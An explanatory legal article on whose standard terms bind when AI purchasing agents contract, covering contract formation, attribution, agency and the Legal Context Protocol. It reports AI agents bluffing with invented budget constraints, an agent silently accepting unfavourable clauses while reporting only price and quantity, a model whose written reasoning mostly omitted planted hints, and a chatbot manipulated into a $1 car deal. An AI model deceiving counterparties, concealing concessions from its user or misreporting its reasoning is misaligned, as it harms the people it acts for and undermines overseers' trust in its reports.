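# Whose Standard Terms Govern When Two AI Agents Make a Deal

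## Standard terms, default rules and AI agents that contract

Businesses rarely write a fresh contract for every sale. Instead, the buyer sends an order, the seller sends a confirmation, and each attaches its standard terms, which are clauses it drafted in advance for all its deals. When the two sets differ, lawyers speak of conflicting forms, or the "battle of the forms", and a court may have to decide which clauses count. The problem is older than computers, but it has a new version now that AI agents have begun to exchange the documents. An AI agent here is software built on an AI model that negotiates, orders or accepts terms for someone without step-by-step human review. Its user (lawyers say "principal") is the person or business it acts for and whom the deal should bind.

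Suppose a buyer's AI agent orders 400 sensors at $50 each, $20,000 in all, and attaches the buyer's standard terms, which make the seller liable for all loss that faulty goods cause. The seller's AI agent sends back a confirmation with the same quantity and price, but attaches the seller's standard terms. These limit the seller's liability to replacing the goods and require arbitration, a private hearing in place of court. No person at either company reads either document. The seller ships the sensors and the buyer pays. The sensors then fail, and the buyer loses $100,000.

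If the buyer's terms govern, the seller owes the full $100,000, five times what it charged, rather than the 400 new sensors it would owe under its own terms. The seller's terms also prevent the buyer from going to court to claim those sensors.

### Offer, acceptance and counter-offer

Under contract law, two parties reach an agreement when one makes an offer and the other accepts it. An offer is a proposal definite enough that the other party can close the deal by saying yes. The buyer's order is an offer. It names the goods, the quantity and the price, and the standard terms attached to it are part of the offer.

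In the traditional common law, the judge-made law of England and of the countries that inherited it, acceptance has to match the offer exactly. A reply that changes any term is a counter-offer, which rejects the original offer and replaces it with a new one. The textbook case is *Hyde v Wrench*, an English decision of 1840. Wrench offered to sell a farm for £1,000, and Hyde replied with £950. Wrench refused, and Hyde then tried to accept the original offer of £1,000. The court found no contract because Hyde's counter-offer had ended the original offer, and Hyde could not revive it alone.

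The seller's agent in the sensor sale labelled its message a confirmation, but the message matches the buyer's offer only on goods, quantity and price, and its clauses on liability and disputes differ. On the traditional analysis, the seller has therefore made a counter-offer, and there is no contract until one of the parties does something more. If another supplier dropped its price to $40 that afternoon, the buyer could buy from that supplier instead.

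But the seller ships, and the buyer takes the goods and pays. A company can accept an offer by conduct as well as by words, and courts are very reluctant to find that there was no contract once both sides have performed. So there is a contract, but it is hard to determine its terms. Some legal systems apply whichever terms arrived last before performance, while others strike out the clauses that conflict.

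Usually nobody has to find out whose terms govern, because the goods work and nobody consults the forms. The conflict between the forms then costs the parties nothing, which is probably a large part of why businesses have tolerated it for so long.

### Two meanings of "default"

Software engineers and lawyers use the word "default" for different things. In software, a default is the setting that applies until someone changes it. The seller's clauses are defaults in that sense, because its system attaches them to every confirmation unless someone instructs it not to. But they are standard terms, written by one party for its own benefit, and calling them anything else invites confusion.

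A default rule is a rule that the law supplies when the parties have no valid agreement on a point. If neither the sensor order nor the confirmation had included small print, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that almost every US state has adopted for sales of goods, would fill the gaps. The seller would have to deliver within a reasonable time, and the sensors would have to be fit for their ordinary purpose. If they were not, the buyer could recover losses that the seller had reason to foresee and that the buyer could not reasonably have prevented. The dispute would go to court, since arbitration needs an agreement to arbitrate.

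Parties can displace most default rules by agreement, and both forms in the sensor sale are meant to do so. The seller's form limits the seller's liability to replacement, while the buyer's form extends it to all loss, foreseeable or not. The default rule lies between the two, though for foreseeable loss it is considerably closer to the buyer's form. Without a term on liability, the seller would carry much more risk than it wants, which is why its form includes one.

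### Why businesses send forms that nobody reads

*Standard-Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (Hillman and Rachlinski, 2002) describes how people usually enter into standard-form contracts on paper. An employee hands the customer a printed form with a few blanks for the basic terms. The business has used the form many times and has spent money perfecting it. The form is long and full of legalese, and the customer is in a hurry. The employee has no authority to change the small print, so the customer can only accept the form as written or refuse it. The article cites an estimate that standard forms make up about 99% of paper contracts.

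One good reason for a business to use a standard form is that it avoids drafting and negotiating each deal. Hillman and Rachlinski add that businesses are better placed than courts to work out which side should carry which risk, so a judge who refuses to enforce a standard term can also hurt customers. For example, if the sensor seller accepted liability for all loss, a single failure like this one would cost the seller the revenue from five such orders, and it would have to charge more than $50 a sensor to cover that. A less flattering reason, according to Hillman and Rachlinski, is that businesses know customers do not read the terms and can use that knowledge to slip in clauses customers would not want.

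The best-known measurement of how few people read standard terms comes from consumer software. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it.

Any visit to the licence that lasted at least one second counted as "opening" it. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) had explained this method in a working paper of the same title, with a somewhat different sample of 45,091 households and 66 companies. They had the exact sequence of pages that each user visited and the time spent on each. Even with such a generous test, the rate was 0.1 or 0.2%, however strictly they defined a shopper. The few who looked tended to be older and richer. People looked more often when they had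 some reason for suspicion, because the seller was small or the product was freeware.

Not reading standard terms is a fairly sensible choice for one shopper, because a clause will probably never matter and someone who dislikes it can't change it anyway. Economists argued that non-readers could be protected even if nearly everyone made that choice. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde put forward this "informed minority" argument in 1979. Sellers in a competitive market cannot tell readers from non-readers, so they have to offer everyone the same terms. If enough customers read the terms and would leave over a bad clause, the seller does better to drop it for everybody, and the non-readers benefit too. Courts have adopted the idea. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Judge Frank Easterbrook enforced a licence that came with boxed software, reasoning that competition among vendors protects consumers.

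In one numerical example from Schwartz and Wilde, the informed minority is a third of consumers, over 150 times the rate that Bakos and colleagues measured. Bakos and colleagues also estimated that offering one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, would cost a software company more than losing every customer who read the licence. By their estimate, this would probably remain true if readers were ten or even a hundred times as common, which would be between 2% and 20% of shoppers.

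This does not prove that the terms are bad. Bakos and colleagues note that other things, especially reputation, may keep sellers in check. The study also looked at people buying software for themselves, whereas a company that signs a large supply contract has lawyers who read it. But probably no lawyer reads the terms of an order for $20,000 of sensors.

Bakos and colleagues argued in 2014 that, because comparison shopping online takes so little effort, the obstacle to becoming informed must be reading and understanding the terms rather than getting hold of them. An AI agent can get through thirty pages of small print in seconds, which removes much of that obstacle for its user. If enough agents checked the terms and refused the bad ones, the informed minority might become an informed majority. It is far from certain that they would, because an agent can process a clause without objecting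 to it, and an agent instructed to find 400 sensors at a good price may have no instructions about liability.

### What AI agents buy and sell in 2026

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers at scale, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Firms differ in how much a human still checks. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system negotiates replenishment terms for low-margin, frequently bought items without human approval. At Maersk, a person approves the final agreement. Other systems can accept clauses from a pre-approved list or move a price within set limits, but leave the critical decisions to people.

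These agents bargain over more than price. Pactum, which sells negotiation software, says the industrial group Honeywell has used it to run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. Pactum is reporting on its own product, but the example involves terms that used to sit in the small print. According to Revilla and Saenz, the chipmaker AMD has gone further into legal work, with an AI tool that autonomously marks up non-disclosure agreements and similar contracts.

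Several consumer AI agents appeared in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, and people have downloaded it an estimated 10 million times or more (*Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI launched always-on agents called Dots the same month. In October Anthropic previewed Claude Duet, which can buy things online with the user's approval. In *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, Southern (2026) describes tools on Shopify, the online-store platform, that let a browser agent update a shopper's checkout and place the order once the buyer confirms it.

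Walmart's plan leaves more to the agent. On 21 October it announced "Agent Profiles", which it planned to launch within a month. Customers register each AI assistant as a separate profile in their Walmart account, then either approve every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. The Straits Times reported that Walmart likened this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The limit restricts how much an agent can spend, but it does not help the customer with an arbitration clause.

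Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduces "new AI agent terms", so the retailer has written standard terms specifically for customers who shop through AI agents. Amazon uses its terms to keep such customers out. In September it blocked Muse, stating in a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate its conditions of use. It had already sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over covert purchases through Perplexity's browser agent. Other retailers fall in between. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout.

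The agent provider, the company that supplies the agent to the user, often has standard terms of its own. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* lists disclaimers of responsibility for what users buy from merchants among the ways providers manage their risk. It also observes that many of these platforms still do not operate fully independently, because providers build in confirmation prompts and purchase limits. The prompts help users catch a wrong item or price, but they probably do little to make users read the standard terms. Shoppers in the software study opened the licence only once or twice in a thousand visits, and shoppers approving an agent's purchase are likely to behave the same way.

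### Whose terms govern, and who notices

The sensor sale raises two questions. The first, which lawyers have long asked, is whose terms govern. The answer depends on whether the agents' messages bind their users at all, which terms each agent actually sent, and which rule a court applies when the forms conflict. Some purchases run through commerce protocols (shared technical formats for exchanging offers, orders and payments), which may or may not carry the terms.

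A user can also lose without knowing it. When the confirmation arrives, the quantity and price match the order, so the buyer's agent reports that the seller has confirmed 400 sensors for $20,000. The report is true, but the agent has also accepted an exclusion of nearly all liability and a promise to arbitrate, and the buyer will learn of both only after the sensors fail. Each of these terms is a silent concession, a term against the user's interest that the agent accepts without objecting or telling the user.

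A shopper whose agent buys from Walmart usually has only this second problem, because the shopper has no standard terms to conflict with Walmart's. Between two businesses, the two problems combine. If the law applies the terms that arrived last, the buyer can lose its whole claim to the $100,000 beyond a box of new sensors because its agent stayed silent. The buyer may lose very little from that silence where the law strikes out conflicting clauses.

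## Checking whether the agents' exchange binds their users

The buyer in the sensor sale has lost $100,000, and the seller is pointing to an arbitration clause that nobody at the buyer's company ever read. An obvious response is that the company never agreed to the clause, because only software saw it. To test that argument, a lawyer would work through four questions in order:

1. Did the exchange form a contract at all?
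2. Does the law treat what each AI agent did as the act of its user? This step is attribution.
3. Did the agent exceed its mandate, meaning the user's recorded instructions and limits?
4. If it did, does that matter against the other side?

A business can rarely avoid a contract by arguing that none was formed or that its AI agent's actions can't be attributed to it. It sometimes can if the agent breached its mandate, mostly where the other side knew or should have known that something was wrong.

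### Contracts that no human read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that covers electronic contract formation. The law firm Proskauer says every US state except New York has adopted it. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without an individual's review. Proskauer thinks today's AI agents arguably fit that definition. The act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but two companies whose systems trade orders and confirmations would struggle to deny that they had agreed.

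Under section 14 of UETA, enacted in Massachusetts as the General Court's *Section 14*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as a shopper who clicks a button knowing that the click will complete the purchase. The section's final clause leaves the contract's terms to the substantive law that applies to it. So the buyer cannot escape the contract by showing that nobody read the documents, but section 14 does not establish that the seller's terms govern it. UETA's drafters stressed this limit in their introductory note, writing that the act is "NOT a general contracting statute".

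The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule for interstate and foreign commerce. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents helped to form it, as long as their actions are "legally attributable to the person to be bound". New York's statute on electronic signatures does not mention electronic agents, and Proskauer suggests that a New York court might turn to E-SIGN to fill the gap.

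Neither act changes the rules of offer and acceptance, so mismatched messages may still fail to form a contract.

### Whose act was it?

E-SIGN requires attribution but does not explain how to establish it. Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if it was that person's act. A party can prove this with any kind of evidence, including evidence that a security procedure worked. The record's legal effect then depends on the circumstances, including any agreement between the parties. Under the official comment, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own because the agent is a tool.

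In practice, the seller would show that the sensor order came from the buyer's account with the buyer's credentials. The order is the buyer's act even if the buyer's own agent misjudged in sending it, but not if an intruder forged it.

According to the comment to section 14, the missing human intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer sees a weakness in this, because the company that programs an AI agent and the customer who uses it are usually different and may want different things. A provider could, for instance, build its agent to favour a partner's shop over better offers elsewhere. Proskauer doubts that this mismatch would shift responsibility for the purchase from the user to the provider, though a larger one could raise harder questions.

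Companies have tried to deny all responsibility for their software, with little success. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after buying his ticket, contrary to the airline's terms. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website and held Air Canada to what the chatbot had told the customer.

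The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the most recent international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review, including "non-deterministic" systems, whose output can vary for the same input. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to recognise a contract solely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it.

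Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an act, that procedure applies. Otherwise the act is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide lists factors that help to identify this person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the sensor sale they all point to the buyer, even if an outside agent provider runs the software. The buyer keeps any claim it has against that provider, since the Model Law does not deal with their relationship.

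The Model Law has no legal force until a country enacts it, and it is unclear whether any has. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all states in December 2024, and the 2025 guide lists no state that had adopted it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws, including this one. By comparison, UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce is in force in some form in more than 100 jurisdictions. For now, the 2024 text is better evidence of how the law may develop than of what a court would apply to the deal for 400 sensors.

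### When the agent exceeds its mandate

Suppose the buyer had told its agent to order up to 400 sensors at no more than $50 each and never to agree to arbitration, but the agent accepted the seller's confirmation, which contained an arbitration clause.

Agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct reasonably lead the agent to believe it may do. It has apparent authority to do what the principal's conduct reasonably leads an outsider to believe the agent may do. If a manager has privately forbidden discounts, a shop assistant has no actual authority to give one, but a customer offered 10% off at the till can usually rely on it.

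The buyer's agent likewise had no actual authority to accept arbitration. But the buyer had put it in charge of ordering parts, and the seller could not see the private instruction. The instruction therefore probably does not protect the buyer against the seller. It would matter much more if the buyer had sent it with the order, because the seller could not then reasonably believe that the agent was free to accept arbitration.

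Agency law was built for agents who are legal persons, which software is not. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can still apply its principles to software. Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, similarly calls algorithms "constructive agents", meaning they are agents for this purpose without being persons. Agency is also the orthodox approach in European law, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* Under that approach, the user is bound only if the AI agent acts under an authority that is enforceable against third parties.

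A user is worse off giving an agent broad instructions than giving it specific ones that it breaches. Gervais and Nay argue that a principal who says "negotiate the best available terms" has given actual authority for a wide range of results, and so bears the risk of a bad one. To see how far software strays from its instructions, they ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between two AI agents. One had to keep costs down and obtain the source code, while the other had to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template or a playbook. Every session ended in agreement, typically in under half the permitted rounds, and the agents produced clauses that nobody had specified. They also bluffed, citing budget ceilings and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions.

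Gervais and Nay read this as a reason to bind the user, who chose to delegate and knows the system better than the other side does. The experiment alone doesn't establish that. It shows that loose mandates normally produce surprising terms, and a lawyer could equally argue that a user who typed one sentence didn't agree to all of those terms. Scholz takes roughly that view, holding that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intent to support a contractual promise. The case for binding the user rests more on the other side's reliance and on the fact that the user could have written a tighter mandate.

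A user can also become bound after the deal is made, by ratifying it. A user who knowingly takes the benefit of an unauthorised deal adopts all of it, including terms the user never saw. In *Agentic...Zombies?*, the contracts scholar Hoffman describes a purchasing agent that completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, through a configuration error, accepts an indemnity clause in the suppliers' favour. On Monday the company takes in the goods and pays the invoices as usual. If it later says it didn't know about the clause, the suppliers will reply that it chose not to look.

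Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, which is optional even for countries that adopt the rest, would give users a narrower way to avoid being bound. The other party may not rely on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the guide, this rule can remove a particular term as well as a whole contract. The guide also records a view from the drafting stage that an outcome is unexpected if the user would have refused it or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms.

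One well-known exchange would satisfy both conditions easily. Gilbert + Tobin describe a man who told a General Motors dealer's chatbot to treat every offer as irrevocable, offered it $1 for a new car and got a yes. No dealer could expect that, and the man plainly knew it. Ordinary small print is much harder to attack in this way, because everybody expects a seller to have some. (Rules that let users undo an agent's error are a separate protection.)

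### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on serious failures in automated trading is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the standing buy and sell orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that generated those orders. The program stopped working, and the exchange's list of open orders dwindled over the next six days.

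On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who were trading with borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency, might not be able to repay it. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which by then came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's software was programmed to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each when the market had too few orders. That was 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the customers' accounts paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

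Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known, but only if that party behaved unconscionably. No human on either side knew the trades were happening, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

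The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contracts were formed. He was Maxime Boonen, a B2C2 director who had written almost all of its trading software. The majority asked whether he had set the fallback price when he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept it, and whether he meant to exploit the mistake. It accepted the trial judge's finding that he chose the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. It also held that the customers' mistake concerned how the exchange would operate, not the terms of the trades. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its own agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

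Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because anybody who saw them would have recognised a fundamental error at once. B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority's method works because B2C2's program was deterministic: the same input always produced the same output. Boonen chose the number 10, so his reasons for choosing it explain the trades. When an agent built on a language model accepts a clause, there may be no person whose reasons explain the acceptance. The model's developers never considered the clause, and the user may only have typed "buy 400 sensors at a good price". The trial judge foresaw this difficulty and remarked that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

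Asking the agent for its reasons does not fill the gap. In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman distinguishes two kinds of log. One records what the agent was told, what it was authorised to do and what it committed to, and companies are getting good at keeping it. The other would be a trustworthy account of why the agent acted as it did, which Hoffman doubts exists for most current models. He cites 2025 research in which Anthropic planted hints that changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers. The model acknowledged the hints in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is old now, but an explanation an agent writes months later at a lawyer's request is still poor evidence of what happened at the time.

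Mance's approach would work better for language models, because a judge can ask what a sensible trader would have thought on seeing the finished deal, whatever software produced it. The drawback is that a party could never be quite sure that an automated deal was final.

### Does agreement need a mind?

In *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, Toomey (2026) makes a more basic objection, rejecting the idea that a contract depends only on outward signs of agreement. In Toomey's central example, as Hoffman recounts it, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies "You got a deal!" To a reasonable onlooker, this looks like a contract. Toomey argues that if only outward signs mattered, courts would have to enforce it, which would be absurd.

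He calls it absurd for two reasons. First, words that come from something without mental states may mean nothing, like clouds that happen to form a sentence. Second, the usual justifications for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices or protecting their reliance, all concern people with minds. Toomey thinks courts look at outward signs because those signs are good evidence of what people really agreed to, and because people lie about it afterwards.

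Gervais and Nay start from the same body of law but reach the opposite conclusion. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller insisted that he had signed as a joke, because his words and conduct reasonably looked serious to the buyer. Gervais and Nay argue that if private intentions can't defeat a contract, software doesn't need private intentions to make one. In their view, a court only has to be able to attribute the outward agreement to someone who can bear the responsibility.

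Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in a 2024 essay that Gervais and Nay cite, treat AI programs as agents that have no intentions but create risks for people. They say the law can either ascribe intentions to such agents or hold the people involved to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Ayres and Balkin thus accept Toomey's premise about minds without accepting his conclusion about contracts.

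Hoffman largely agrees with Toomey on the theory but thinks the widget example is too easy. Users deploy real agents, and suppliers ship goods in reliance on what those agents send. If companies could escape a deal by saying "my agent did it, not me", they would deploy agents more aggressively and disown the bad deals. Toomey allows for two humans who agree in advance to accept whatever a program produces, but in the cases Hoffman expects, the users authorised the agent and never the particular transaction.

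One attempt to cover those cases treats switching on an agent as an open offer to contract on whatever terms the agent reaches, an idea Gilbert + Tobin attribute to a scholar named Oliver. Ian Kerr had already objected to this kind of reasoning in a 2015 piece for the University of Ottawa. He wrote that people who deploy such programs don't know whether or when an offer will go out or what it will contain, so they are not "offerors" in any familiar sense. He seems right about how people ordinarily use the word, but his objection is weaker where a statute has already settled the matter, as section 14 has in 49 states.

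Hoffman argues against Gervais and Nay that whether a contract binds someone is a separate question from what it binds them to. Outward signs may settle whether someone is bound but leave the terms unsettled when the words are ambiguous. His example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, the English case about cotton arriving on a ship called *Peerless*, when there turned out to be two ships of that name. Courts usually resolve such ambiguities from the parties' past dealings, the customs of the trade or what the negotiators understood. A judge may have none of these when two agents close a single deal overnight. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* similarly narrows the inquiry to when a user's earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to assent to particular terms.

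### The sensor sale

The companies have a contract for the 400 sensors because both performed. Under Section 14, the objection that nobody read the messages fails. If warehouse staff accepted the delivery and an accounts clerk approved the invoice, humans carried out the final steps anyway.

Attribution is just as straightforward, because each company deployed its own agent to trade parts and the messages came from its own systems. The buyer's ban on arbitration was a private instruction, so the buyer would probably have to pursue its agent provider for the breach. That claim may also fail, because providers write disclaimers into their terms.

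The buyer's best argument is that it attached its own terms to the order, and those terms made the seller liable for all loss. The seller's agent received them, so the seller had reason to know that the buyer did not want a cap on liability. If article 8 applied, this would help the buyer establish what the seller should have known. But the buyer would also have to show that it could not reasonably have expected its agent to accept a liability cap or an arbitration clause, and both are common in sellers' forms. It could show this more easily if the confirmation had raised the price from $50 to $500.

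So the buyer cannot undo the purchase by blaming its software. It can still argue that its own liability clause, not the seller's, is part of the contract. For that, it needs to prove what the agents sent each other and whether either set of terms was attached.

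## Establishing which terms each agent sent and accepted

To rely on its own liability clause, the buyer has to show that its agent sent the clause, what the seller's agent sent back, and which came first. This was easy with paper forms because each company kept both documents. After a sale between agents, the record may be "partial, inconsistent between the parties, or absent altogether", according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. The association was promoting its own remedy, but the concern is reasonable, because a company could easily find that it had kept only proof of a $20,000 payment.

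### Five sets of terms in one sale

The sensor sale involved two sets of standard terms. It would have involved five if the companies had met on an online marketplace and the buyer's agent had paid by card.

| Terms | Whose relationship they cover | When they usually come in |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's order terms | Buyer and seller | With the order |
| Seller's terms | Buyer and seller | With the confirmation, or earlier if the seller posts them online |
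| Marketplace's terms | The marketplace and each trader | When a company opens its account |
| Agent provider's terms | The provider and the user | When the user signs up for the agent |
| Payment network's rules | Banks and, through them, merchants and cardholders | When a company gets a card or starts taking cards |

Only the buyer's and seller's terms deal directly with what the seller owes for faulty sensors, but the others can still matter. The agent provider's terms affect whether the buyer can recover anything if its agent ignored instructions. Card rules may let the buyer reverse the payment through its bank, but that returns at most the $20,000 price, a fifth of what the buyer lost. A marketplace can impose its own dispute process on traders or ban AI agents.

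A lawyer would start with the standing agreements that the companies accepted when they opened their accounts, and find the version in force on the day of the sale. The current version may differ, because platforms usually post such terms without negotiating them and reserve the right to change them unilaterally, as FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* points out.

The lawyer would next use both companies' logs to reconstruct the sequence of order, confirmation, shipment, delivery and payment, and would check whether each message included the sender's terms. If the seller's system reads only a product code, a quantity and a price, it may have discarded the buyer's attachment on arrival, and the seller will say it never received any terms. The sequence of events can decide the case because some courts apply the last-shot rule, under which the last terms sent before performance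 govern.

### What the commerce protocols carry

A commerce protocol defines what information an order can contain. Before the buyer and seller deal with each other, the protocol's designers have therefore partly decided whether an order can include a company's terms.

OpenAI and Stripe publish the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which handles checkout. Google built the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with several retailers to do much the same job. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The Legal Context Protocol aims to add the legal part that its creators think these three lack. Its reference list cites the April 2026 specifications of ACP and UCP and version 0.2 of AP2.

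According to the Legal Context Protocol's *The Problem*, as of March 2026 ACP, UCP and AP2 all let a user authorise payment within limits and let a merchant accept or decline. It gives UCP partial credit for recording that someone accepted the terms. None of the three identifies the exact text of the terms, ties that text to the payment or provides for disputes.

The Legal Context Protocol's *ACP Integration* notes that an ACP checkout response can include links to the merchant's terms of use, privacy policy and return policy. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, reports that UCP also has a field for a link to the terms. But a link proves only where the terms were, because if the seller later edits the page, the link in the buyer's records will lead to the new version.

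These links also lead to the merchant's documents. ACP accepts data beyond the fields it defines, so a developer could probably add a link to the buyer's terms, but nothing in particular would prompt the seller's software to open it.

AP2 covers only part of the user's side of the deal. Four Pillars describes AP2's "Cart Mandate" as a signed record of which items an agent may buy and up to what amount. In the sensor sale, this record could prove that the buyer authorised 400 sensors at no more than $50 each, but it would not settle whether the buyer authorised the agent to agree to arbitration. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) likewise notes that a consumer who gives an agent $3,000 to book a holiday has approved a budget, and the agent still makes many choices within it.

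### How the Legal Context Protocol works

On 24 June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, released the Legal Context Protocol, which no one is required to adopt. The founding contributors included Google, IBM and Wayfair, but not OpenAI, Stripe or Coinbase. Four Pillars sees a risk that those three will build the same functions into their own protocols instead.

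Under the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a seller puts a file called legal-context.json at a fixed place on its web domain, where any agent can find it. The file's only required field, "terms", gives the address of the seller's legal terms. Those terms must be a separate document that an agent can download, rather than a section of a web page.

The seller can add a fingerprint of the document. This is a code that a standard formula, SHA-256, computes from the contents of a file. Anyone who runs the formula on the same file gets the same code, and changing a single comma produces a different one. A purchase that uses the fingerprint goes roughly like this:

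1. The buyer's agent fetches the seller's file and finds the address of the terms.
2. The seller's system proposes a deal and quotes the fingerprint of the terms that apply to it.
3. The agent downloads the terms, computes the fingerprint itself and stops if the two codes differ.
4. If they match, the agent saves a copy of the terms and pays.
5. The seller sends a receipt containing the same fingerprint.

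The fingerprint comes before the payment because, as Four Pillars explains, the seller might otherwise change the terms after the agent found them but before it paid. After the sale, either company can recompute the fingerprint from its saved copy. If the seller's terms had promised a refund as well as new sensors, the seller could not later pass off a version without the refund, because its fingerprint would be different.

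The protocol has four levels, which its creators want users to match to the stakes:

- **Level 1** has only the file and the address of the terms.
- **Level 2** adds the fingerprint.
- **Level 3** adds a signature. The buyer's agent uses a cryptographic key to sign the fingerprint, the details of the deal and the time.
- **Level 4** adds machine-readable details of how to bring a dispute, return goods and contact the seller's lawyers.

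The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* follows one business buyer through all four levels. At Level 3, the buyer lets its agent sign alone for up to $10,000, so a $25,000 annual commitment goes to a person, who reads the terms and approves them. With the same limit, someone at the sensor buyer would have looked at the $20,000 order before it went through and might well have noticed the arbitration clause.

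A fingerprint proves what a document contained, but a court still has to decide whether the document binds anyone. The arbitration association acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". The association has a stake in the protocol's adoption, because the seller in the worked example sends its disputes to arbitration under the association's rules.

### Only the seller's terms have a place

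At the lowest level of the Legal Context Protocol, an agent consents to the terms by going ahead with the purchase. The protocol's *Level 1* describes an agent that finds and reads the terms, then either declines or continues, and states that "Proceeding constitutes consent." The page is advisory and comes from a version 1.4 draft from just before the launch. Four Pillars and the pricing-software company Quicklizard, in *The Legal Context Protocol*, describe the same rule in the released version.

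A buyer has no equivalent way to send terms of its own. Instead, it has a "buyer policy", a set of limits that its agent checks before committing. The Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* lists possible limits, such as a maximum price, acceptable countries' laws and acceptable arbitration bodies. The check can permit the deal, reject it or refer it to a person, but it cannot propose a different liability clause. Buyers usually keep the policy private, although they may reveal parts of it so that sellers can avoid making unsuitable offers.

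Under the Legal Context Protocol's *Private and Custom Terms*, the seller's server generates even the terms written for a single customer, and the buyer's agent downloads them. This procedure gives the buyer no way to reply with its own draft, although the protocol's comparison with its rivals lists "dynamic negotiation" as one of its features. The two companies could negotiate by some other route first and then have the seller's server publish the result.

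Suppose the sensor sale had run through Level 1. The seller has already posted its terms, and the buyer's agent finds them, orders 400 sensors and pays. In the original sale the buyer made the offer and the seller's confirmation was a counter-offer, but now the seller in effect proposes and the buyer accepts. The seller's terms become part of the contract, and a rule that strikes out conflicting clauses can't help the buyer because there is only one form.

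If the terms bind the buyer, it is no better off than if it had sent an order form and the other side's terms had prevailed in full. Better evidence worsens the buyer's position in one respect, because the fingerprint can prove exactly which unfavourable terms its agent accepted.

The buyer policy might not have caught the problem either. To stop hidden instructions in a document from manipulating the agent, the drafters want the policy to use structured data, such as the named arbitration body, and ignore the prose of the terms. The policy could enforce a ban on arbitration if the seller filled in the optional field for disputes. But *The Standard* lists no field for liability, so the replacement-only clause would appear only in the prose. The agent might read it there and object. If it didn't, the buyer would silently accept the clause even though every check had passed.

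The drafters recognise part of the danger, warning that if a buyer signs at Level 3 and has no policy, the seller alone decides what the buyer is agreeing to. Having a policy limits the seller's power because the buyer can walk away. This gives the buyer real power when ten suppliers sell the same sensor on different terms, but little if they all post the same liability cap.

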